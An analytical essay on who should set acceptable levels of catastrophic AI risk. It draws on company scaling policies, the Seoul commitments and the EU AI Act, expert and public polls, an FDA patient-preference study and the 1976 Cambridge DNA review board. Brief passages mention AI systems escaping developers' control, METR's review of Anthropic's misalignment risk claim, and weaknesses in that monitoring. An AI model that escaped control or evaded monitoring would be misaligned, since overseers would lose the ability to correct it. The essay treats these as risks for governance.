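Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The third version, released in February 2026, no longer committed the company to pause on its own. Anthropic (2026) described the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

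Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. It includes a safety roadmap, published risk reports, rules for external review, recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of changes, the oversight trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and the company's choice of reviewers has needed the trust's approval. These powers help the trust check the risk estimate, but they do not include a veto over the decision to accept the risk.

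A company may accept a risk long before it releases a system. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that many have little formal process for deciding when that is safe. An outside body that reviews only public releases would miss dangers that could arise during internal use, such as a system escaping its developers' control.

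### What governments have asked for

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could base the thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a system, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had crossed them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

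These Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds, so a company can keep its commitments while tolerating a high risk. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would work on their own thresholds before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) saw this as a sign that governments were willing to challenge the industry's self-imposed limits. Both pledges also called for input from a range of trusted actors. Six months after the Paris summit, however, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) still found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

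The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that might cause harm on a very large scale. It treats the use of more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training as a sign that a model belongs in this group. Measures to manage these models' risks must be proportionate to the severity and probability of the harm.

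Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which the Commission published in 2025. Ziosi and colleagues describe what it requires on acceptance. A company must:

- set criteria for which risks it will accept, and apply them with a margin of safety
- add safeguards when a risk is unacceptable, and hold back or withdraw the model if they are not enough
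- report its reasons for going ahead.

The margin of safety allows for errors in the tests and for later improvements to the model. For example, a company that considers a model too dangerous once it completes half of a set of hacking tasks might act when the model completes a third. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often lacked such a margin.

Under the code, the company estimates the risk, writes the acceptance criteria and decides whether the model meets them. The EU's AI Office receives the company's framework, and the Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Seoul commitments give no outside body that power. But neither the Act nor the code sets an acceptable probability, and a company may describe its risk in words such as "moderate". To overrule a company, the Commission would have to argue that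 the level of risk the company accepted was too high, without an official level to compare it with. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million for each violation of it. The fines make a company's promises in its framework matter more, but they also give the company a reason to promise less. Governments can sometimes block a model by other legal means, such as export controls, without deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

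### Who gets consulted

One of SaferAI's 65 criteria is whether a company consults the public or seeks guidance from regulators about how much risk to tolerate. Eleven of the twelve companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it draws on published research and information from industry forums, which is not the same as consulting the public.

The overall scores were low too, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a good deal just by copying one another, except on public consultation, where there was almost no good practice to copy.

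These scores measure what companies have put in writing, so a company could be consulting people without mentioning it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring also involves judgment, and their weights reflect a view about what matters. The item on consultation makes up half of a group of criteria worth 20% of the part on setting a tolerance, which is worth 35% of one of four equal sections. A company that ignored the public entirely would therefore lose less than one percentage point of its total score.

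Experts outside the AI companies are uneasy about letting the companies decide what level of risk is acceptable. In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues surveyed specialists for the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They invited 379 people, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

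| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set them | 1.08 |
| The public should have input | 0.66 |
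| Risk thresholds should rest on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on limits in other industries | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on revealed preferences | −0.02 |

The experts also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest could influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). But the public ranked last among six possible sources of input, behind AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). Some participants worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to give useful advice. That is a better reason to exclude the public from estimating the risk than from deciding whether it is acceptable.

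The rating for revealed preferences measures support for inferring acceptable risk from the risks people take in activities such as driving, as Starr did. It does not show what experts think of asking people directly how much risk they would accept, because the survey did not include that as a basis for a threshold. The survey also had no question about who should make the final decision if a panel disagreed.

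Private-sector participants were neutral on average about whether capability thresholds should reflect an unacceptable level of risk (−0.08), while the others tended to agree that they should (0.70). The private-sector group was also less keen on notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). These averages are rough because only about a fifth of the sample worked in the private sector. The participants were also mostly people already involved in AI policy or research, and nearly a third lived in the United States.

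The OECD ran a public consultation alongside the expert survey. Forty-five people took part, three of whom had also answered the survey. The consultation was open to everyone, but it suited mainly specialists because its questions covered topics such as thresholds based on computing power.

Even limited consultation can change what counts as an intolerable risk. In November 2024, Raman and colleagues published a draft covering dangerous capabilities that people might deliberately misuse. They then held a workshop with people from universities, companies, civil society and government. The revised version added gradual harms, including large-scale discrimination and job losses from automation. The participants were professionals, and randomly chosen citizens might have made different changes, or none.

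### Regulators or technologists?

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. Setting a threshold requires value judgments, which companies already make implicitly whenever they release a model. Once they have estimated a model's risk, they have a strong incentive to judge it acceptable. A limit set in advance by someone else would make that harder, but it would also make companies more tempted to underestimate the risk, so regulators would need to check companies' estimates or make their own.

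Few regulators could do that today. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now. They suggest that, in the meantime, crossing a threshold could require a company to notify the regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. With that power, a regulator could refuse a risk before it had finished its own standard.

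In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that because governments have not agreed how much risk to tolerate, technologists have taken over a choice that should belong to democratic institutions. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and write mainly about military AI. According to them, Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should only measure the risk, and that it is a mark of autocracy when experts also decide how much is acceptable.

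Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with nuclear power, for which they say broad democratic deliberation set the limits even during the Cold War. But appointed officials chose many of those limits, often by copying other industries or countries. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of 1 death per 10,000 people a year, but the regulators who imposed limits had legal mandates, which AI companies lack. The criticism of AI companies holds even if the older system was less democratic than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest.

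They also call the risk of extinction speculative, and think AI developers use it, along with talk of an arms race, as a pretext for discarding established safety limits. Many AI safety researchers would disagree. But the argument about authority doesn't depend on this view, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has at least as much reason as a skeptic to object when a company accepts that risk for everyone.

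### The argument from competitors

Developers defend going ahead partly by pointing to the benefits. In its 2018 AI principles, for instance, Google promised to proceed with a risky application only where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Under that rule, Google judged both the risks and the benefits.

Their more distinctive argument is that if a careful company stops, a less careful one may build the same system anyway. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival developed a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that the added risk "attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in the third version of its framework. Meta's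 threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the restriction could cease to apply if another company had an equally dangerous model.

The argument for a careful company joining the race can be sound. Suppose a careless company would build superintelligence at a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careful one at 4%. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 10%. If it joins and has an even chance of getting there first, the average risk is 7%. But competition may also make both companies hurry. If that raises each company's risk by half, to 15% and 6%, the average becomes 10.5%, slightly higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

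The companies decide which case applies. This is a factual question, but they stand to gain from one of the answers. Each company also has reason to think it is more careful than the others. Stelling and colleagues point out that clauses like these make the companies' standards depend on one another, so when one lowers its safeguards, the others may follow.

Even if joining reduces the risk from 10% to 7%, it is only the better of two options open to a single company. Governments may have a third option, which is to hold back all the companies together. The argument from competitors is therefore a weak reason for the public to accept the 7%, though it is a good reason for a company to support binding rules, as Anthropic's clause partly recognised.

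Khlaaf and Myers West criticize the argument that the United States must move quickly on AI to stay ahead of China. They reply that if the armed forces adopt unreliable AI systems under looser safety standards, adversaries will have more weaknesses to exploit, and the United States could lose the advantage it hurried to protect. They also point out that engineers developed modern risk analysis during a nuclear arms race, so rivalry alone doesn't make safety limits impossible.

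Developers have two further reasons to avoid rigid limits. A company that has promised to stop at a threshold has an incentive to find that its model has not reached it, so a more flexible policy could lead to more honest testing. Safety methods are also changing quickly, and a rule that seems sensible today may soon be out of date. Both are good reasons to let someone revise the limits, but the company does not have to be the one to do it.

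### Proposals and checks since late 2025

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.

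The statement comes close to Lowrance's division of labour, in which scientists estimate the risk and the public decides whether to accept it. Either group could refuse. But scientists cannot agree that something is safe without a standard of safety, so if the public is to choose that standard, it must do so before the scientists report. The statement also leaves open which public must agree, how anyone would measure its support and who would declare the conditions met.

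Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, examined the claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

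That reason becomes weaker as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than it did in the published evidence.

In this case Anthropic estimated the risk, METR checked the estimate, and Anthropic decided whether to accept the risk. METR could object publicly but could not stop anything. METR agreed that the risk was low, but that does not settle whether it was low enough to accept. Kent similarly accepted the physicists' bound on the collider's risk but not their description of the collider as safe.

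On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Like Compton's reported preference for slavery over extinction, this ranks two outcomes without specifying what chance of the worse one would be acceptable.

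An agreement of this kind would answer the argument about competitors, at least among the companies that joined. But it would set another capability threshold, so somebody would still have to decide which safeguards are adequate for the risk at each level. If the companies decided that together, they would be accepting the risk jointly instead of individually, and people outside the industry would be no better able to refuse it.

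The companies also disagree about how to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it as the measure would also push companies towards training by trial and error, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

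On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an agreement between governments. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain intends to seek support for it during its 2027 presidency of the G20.

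Independent checks would give people outside the companies a larger part in estimating the risk, and elected governments would have a say in the rules. But the principle that humans must always keep control leaves open how small the chance of losing it must be, and a government could refuse a particular project only if its own laws allowed it to. Britain may wait to pass such laws. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before the national AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September.

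## What people say when asked how much risk they accept

A government that wanted to set an acceptable level of AI risk could ask its citizens what level they would accept. Several surveys since 2025 have asked similar questions, but most of the answers are hard to turn into a limit. Two older cases, an American survey of patients and a citizens' board in Massachusetts, show what slower methods can add.

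### The Australian survey

Researchers at the University of Queensland questioned 933 Australians for the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence. According to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), they compiled the technical report on November 26, 2025. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes the main results:

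- 94% expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
- Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

Most polls on AI ask only whether people are worried, but two of these questions state a probability and what people would gain or give up.

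By Bostrom's formula, someone with 40 years left who cares only about living longer should accept a risk of up to one in three for 20 extra years of life. People who refuse a 1% risk must therefore either care about something else, such as their children or the survival of humanity, or not believe the offer. Disbelief is quite likely, since only 23% of respondents trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

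The support for delay also goes well beyond the 1.9 years that Bostrom's formula allows for the same cut in risk. A majority would support a delay of 50 years, which many of them would not outlive. They may be thinking of later generations, or they may have paid little attention to the number of years. A survey that gave each person a single, randomly chosen length of delay could help separate these explanations. As Noetel describes it, the question also assumed that waiting would work, though a real pause might fail or make things worse.

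### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than people expect?

Noetel claims that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the aviation standard Australians expect, based on expert forecasts, or 30,000 times riskier based on AI experts' figures. The article compares this to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

The aviation figures are a 1 in 30 million chance of death per flight and about 150 deaths a year, which are consistent if people make about 4.5 billion passenger journeys a year. For AI, Noetel cites forecasts of a 2 to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. These match the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance at 2.13% and AI specialists put it at 12%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38%, and AI specialists put it at 3%.

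Expected deaths can be calculated from these forecasts by assuming that extinction would kill eight billion people, any smaller catastrophe would kill 800 million, and the risk is spread over 75 years.

| | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a smaller catastrophe | 1.75% | 9% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 44 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 590,000 | 4.2 million |
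| Multiple of aviation's 150 deaths | About 3,900 | About 28,000 |

The results are so close to 4,000 and 30,000 that the claim is probably based on this or very similar arithmetic. The lower figure also fits the Dreamliner comparison, since 590,000 deaths a year is about 1,600 a day.

Both figures are expected deaths per year worldwide, but the 150 deaths come from a record of actual accidents, while the 590,000 are an average over possible futures. If the superforecasters are right, there is about a 98% chance that no such catastrophe happens. About two-thirds of their total comes from the 0.38% chance of extinction, which is the hardest part of the forecast to check.

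The image of five airliner crashes a day also exaggerates the risk to each person, because it can lead readers to imagine boarding one of those planes. The 590,000 expected deaths are spread over eight billion people, so each person's risk is about 1 in 13,500 a year, the same as from taking six ordinary flights every day. That is still far more than most people would choose, but much less than the risk of boarding a plane that might well crash.

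A larger problem is that it's unclear what respondents meant. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as flying may be thinking of strict testing and independent accident investigations, or of a chatbot that doesn't give dangerous medical advice. Probably few were thinking about expected deaths from extinction. Taken literally, the aviation standard would allow 150 deaths a year for 75 years, or 11,250 deaths. For a danger that would kill everyone, that equals a probability of about 1.4 in a million by 2100, roughly half of Compton's reported limit.

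The survey's results suggest that people did not mean this. If half refused a 1% risk and the other half would have accepted it, then at least 44% of respondents both wanted aviation-level safety and would have accepted the 1%. If the catastrophe is extinction, 1% is about 7,000 times the aviation level. Those people may still be consistent, because the question about the 1% risk included huge benefits and the aviation question included none. Fischhoff would have expected the level of risk people accept to change with the benefits. But the aviation answer therefore can't serve as the public's limit for every decision about AI, and the figure of 4,000 compares a forecast with a standard that many respondents would relax if the benefits were large enough.

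### American polls

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, just before the institute published its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Of those surveyed, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible.

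These results show that few Americans support a race to superhuman AI, but not how much risk people would accept, because "proven safe" doesn't specify a level of risk. One respondent may have wanted a risk below one in a billion, while another might have been satisfied if most scientists stopped worrying.

People's answers also depend on the alternatives they are given. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey in which 1,007 likely American voters had to choose between pairs of policies. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe.

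| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the same ban was 63% in one question and 21% in another. These answers are consistent, because all three results fit a ranking with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. But a campaigner and an AI company could truthfully make opposite claims about whether most voters want a ban, by each citing a different question.

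In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, yet only 21% chose a similar-sounding ban over standards. The two proposals differ somewhat, because AI could be more powerful than today's systems without being smarter than humans. The question format probably matters too, since people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, and this one didn't include any drawbacks or alternatives.

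The polling company Public First surveyed Americans for Politico in September 2026, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported the results in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). In the poll, 43% thought it acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries if that was necessary to make AI safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. When asked whether to pause work on more advanced systems or continue for the sake of the benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue.

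Those shares are much smaller than the 82% who wanted companies to demonstrate control, but the polls differ in many ways besides the mention of a downside, and those differences may explain part of the gap. A poll the same month for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Opinion is more evenly divided when a question mentions no particular danger. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 35% of Americans agreed that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks and 37% disagreed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits. Many people who want tight control of AI therefore don't object to it in principle.

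### How far to trust the answers

People find it hard to tell small probabilities apart. A one-in-a-million chance is 10,000 times smaller than a one-in-100 chance, but both can feel like "a small chance that everyone dies". *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (Hammitt and Graham, 1999) reviewed surveys that asked what people would pay to reduce small risks. In theory, someone should pay about twice as much for twice the reduction, but respondents' offers often rose by much less.

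The Australian result could have the same weakness. Half of the respondents refused a 1% risk, but some of them might have refused any risk that a researcher described as catastrophic. A survey could test this by asking one randomly chosen group about a 1% risk, another about 0.01% and a third about one in a million. If half of each group refused, the survey would show that many people reject this kind of gamble, but not how much risk anyone would accept. A person may have good reasons to reject it at any probability, but a regulator could not turn that answer into a numerical limit.

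The benefits are hypothetical as well. Nobody has lived through the end of climate change or gained 20 healthy years from AI, so respondents have to imagine both while reading a single sentence. To consider a 1% risk, many also have to imagine a danger they don't believe in. In October 2025, Roy Morgan (2025) asked 1,413 Australians by text message whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 75% said no.

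Even people who believe in the danger may not give it much thought. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. This group consisted of the 25% of voters who did not name AI as one of their two most important issues and the roughly 2% who did. The 25% may have thought that politicians could do nothing about the danger, or many of them may have had no firm belief and answered because someone asked.

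Few people have ever considered what chance of extinction they would accept in exchange for a cure for cancer. Psychologists who study how people express values have long suspected that people answer unfamiliar questions like this one by working out a view on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind. This is why the wording of Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem could reverse people's choices, and why Fischhoff thought each person would need a long interview.

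Recent news can also influence these views. Public First held its poll in a week when two Anthropic employees had publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, warn that results in this field depend heavily on question framing, sample and timing. They also found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States or Britain, so American and British polls are a poor guide to what people worldwide would accept.

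Polls may still reveal things that the formal models leave out. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. If people cared only about the length of their own lives, the old should worry least, because they have the fewest years to lose. Concern about AI includes much more than extinction, but the pattern suggests that older people would not take a gamble simply because a formula showed it was in their interest.

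Results that stay the same when the question changes are the most useful for a real decision. Some kind of oversight won majority support, from 59% to 78%, in all eight of the AI Policy Institute's differently worded questions. Voters also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. A government could reasonably conclude that the public does not want companies to set the level of risk, but it would need another method to decide what that level should be.

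### Patients who traded risk for weight loss

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, used such a method for obesity treatments. It had to decide how much risk from an implant or operation was reasonable for a given weight loss, and doctors and patients might well disagree. *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (Ho, Gonzalez et al., 2015) describes the survey the agency sponsored of 540 American adults with a body mass index of at least 30, the usual threshold for obesity.

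The researchers used a method called a **discrete-choice experiment**. They showed each person pairs of imaginary weight-loss devices and asked which one they would choose, rather than asking them to name an acceptable risk. One device might produce a large weight loss with a higher chance of death, and the other a smaller loss with a lower chance. The devices also differed in other ways, such as how long the weight loss would last.

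Analysts can work out a maximum acceptable risk from the choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device's value to patients is:

0.2 × (percentage of body weight lost) − 4 × (deaths per 1,000 patients)

In the usual model, the larger the difference in value between two devices, the more often people choose the better one. They choose each device half the time if the values are equal, and the better one about 73% of the time if the values differ by one point. The analysts find the two weights, here 0.2 and 4, that best reproduce the choices people made.

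A device that reduces body weight by 10% gains 2 points. It loses 2 points if it kills 0.5 patients per 1,000, so a typical patient would accept a risk of death of up to 1 in 2,000 for this weight loss. No one had to state that limit. A more cautious group might put a weight of 40 on deaths instead of 4, and its limit would be 1 in 20,000.

Ho and colleagues found that patients differed widely in how much risk they would accept. Risk-tolerant patients would accept a 0.01% chance of death in return for losing about 10% of their body weight and keeping it off for five years. More cautious patients wanted a larger benefit for the same risk.

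In January 2015 the agency approved the Maestro system, an implant that sends electrical pulses to a nerve between the brain and the stomach. In the company's trial, patients with the working device had lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than the comparison group, which fell short of the main target of ten. The agency's outside advisers voted five to four that the company had not shown the device to be effective, but six to two, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. When the agency announced the approval, it cited the survey as showing that some patients would accept the risks of such a device for the weight loss they could expect.

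The survey was one of several pieces of evidence, and the officials still made the decision. But it gave them a reason to approve a modest benefit, and their own judgment of what was worth the risk might not have given them that reason.

A similar experiment on AI could offer people pairs of plans. One plan might launch superintelligence in five years, bring cures for most cancers, and carry a 2% chance of extinction. Another might take 20 years and carry a 0.1% chance. Researchers could also vary who received the benefits, which matters to anyone who agrees with Hansson about fair exchange. The answers would show how much extra delay people accept for each reduction in risk, and how much their limits differ.

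Researchers have begun to use paired choices to study views on AI policy. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents compared two proposals for regulation, which could differ in their aim (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation) and their scope (national or international). Their choices can show which aim people prefer, but not the maximum risk they would accept, because safety is a goal in these proposals, with no probability attached.

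The method has limits that matter more for AI than for obesity. A model fitted to risks between 0.1% and 5% is little help in predicting what people would choose at a risk of one in a million, where their choices might be completely different. If a respondent always picks the plan with the lower chance of extinction, the analysts learn only that the person's maximum acceptable risk is lower than the survey could measure. Respondents choosing between plans for AI would also have no experience of either the danger or the benefit, whereas the patients knew what it was like to live with obesity.

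The FDA could also approve a device that only some patients wanted, because the others could decline it, but a government cannot limit the risk from superintelligence to the people who accept it. If a choice experiment on AI found that a quarter of people would accept a 5% risk and another quarter would accept almost none, officials would still need a rule for deciding between them.

### The Cambridge board

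In the summer of 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard was planning a laboratory for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some scientists feared that a bacterium with new genes might escape and spread disease. Others thought the danger was tiny and the likely medical benefits were large. The National Institutes of Health had just issued safety guidelines, but Mayor Alfred Vellucci did not think federal officials and university scientists should settle the matter for the city.

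The city council held public hearings and asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the more hazardous experiments for three months, and later for another three. The city manager appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on whether these experiments would endanger public health in Cambridge. None of its eight members did research on recombinant DNA. A heating-oil dealer chaired the board, and the other members included a nun who worked at a local hospital, a doctor, a structural engineer, a social worker and a university teacher of environmental policy.

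The board spent more than 100 hours on the question over about four months. Members heard from and questioned scientists on both sides. At one long session, supporters and opponents of the research debated each other in front of the board, which let members see which claims held up when challenged by someone who understood the biology.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under conditions stricter than the federal guidelines. The conditions included better training for laboratory staff, tests of the bacteria the scientists used, monitoring for escapes, and a city committee to oversee the work. The city council turned the recommendations into an ordinance the following month. The most dangerous class of experiment, which neither university was planning, remained banned.

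The board considered a particular proposal, asked what could make it safer, and judged the improved version acceptable, without ever stating an acceptable probability. This is close to Fischhoff's view that people accept options rather than levels of risk. Unlike poll respondents, who can choose only from the options listed, the board's members could add their own conditions.

The board's report argued that such decisions "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". The board had good reason to think ordinary people could handle the subject. It had neither stopped the research, as many scientists had feared, nor approved it as it stood, as many had hoped.

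The case has several weaknesses as a precedent for AI. A city official picked the eight members, so they were not a random sample and could not claim to represent everyone in Cambridge. Nor did they represent people in Boston, although bacteria could have crossed the river. They were asked to consider only public health, not the wider moral objections to altering living things. The city could also watch the laboratories and tighten its rules if something went wrong, but it would be too late to do that after an uncontrollable AI had been launched. A board considering AI would have to look much harder at conditions that apply before a launch, such as who can stop it and what evidence they must see.

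### Deliberation on AI

No citizens' assembly or deliberative poll on AI since 2025 appears to have asked its members what chance of catastrophe they would accept. So nobody knows whether spending months hearing evidence would make people more willing or less willing to take the risk.

An earlier exercise shows how easily the question of how much risk people accept can be left out. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans took part in a project to set priorities for AI safety, and OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results. Participants compared statements in pairs and could add their own, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). The statement they ranked highest was a warning against relying too much on technology that people don't understand. Participants wrote all five of the highest-ranked statements, even though the organisers had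 written 92 of the 136.

But the organisers also removed statements they could not act on, giving as an example one that argued humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. This made sense for a project meant to improve tests of language models, but it left people who opposed developing AI at all with no way to say so. A panel on acceptable risk would need to include refusal among its options, because otherwise its members could choose only the terms on which AI went ahead.

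There is a little evidence on whether arguments about AI catastrophe can change people's minds. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why superintelligence might kill everyone. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

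Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power rose by six percentage points, and 54 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and the rest did not change it.

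The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they were hardly typical. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors. Audience members gave their views on how likely a catastrophe was, not on what risk would be worth taking. The result is most useful as a warning to panel organisers. If an hour with one main speaker can move newcomers this much, the choice of speakers could decide a panel's conclusion. The Cambridge board reduced this problem by making scientists with opposing views answer each other.

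It is also hard to predict which way balanced information would shift people's views. The Future of Life Institute found that respondents who knew more about AI tended to see both its benefits and dangers, and wanted tighter safeguards. Dreksler and colleagues report that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic, though they can be more concerned about particular risks. Neither result shows how learning more would change a person's views, since people already interested in AI may have had different views from the start.

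Interest in holding such panels has grown. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. In October 2026, Frazier interviewed Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, about using assemblies for AI policy (*Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*). Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make community assemblies part of international negotiations.

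An assembly could draw on the two older cases. Organisers could choose members at random and give them the same choice experiment before and after they heard the evidence. If the highest risk a typical member would accept for the same benefits fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the change would show how much the first answer depended on not having thought about the question. A second assembly with different speakers would show how much the result depended on the organisers' choice of speakers. Members could then examine a specific plan, as the Cambridge board did, and say under what conditions they would accept it.

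At the pace of the Cambridge board, such an assembly would take about four months, and AI companies can release several new models in that time. It could still set limits and conditions in advance for whole classes of system, and regulators could apply them to each new model.
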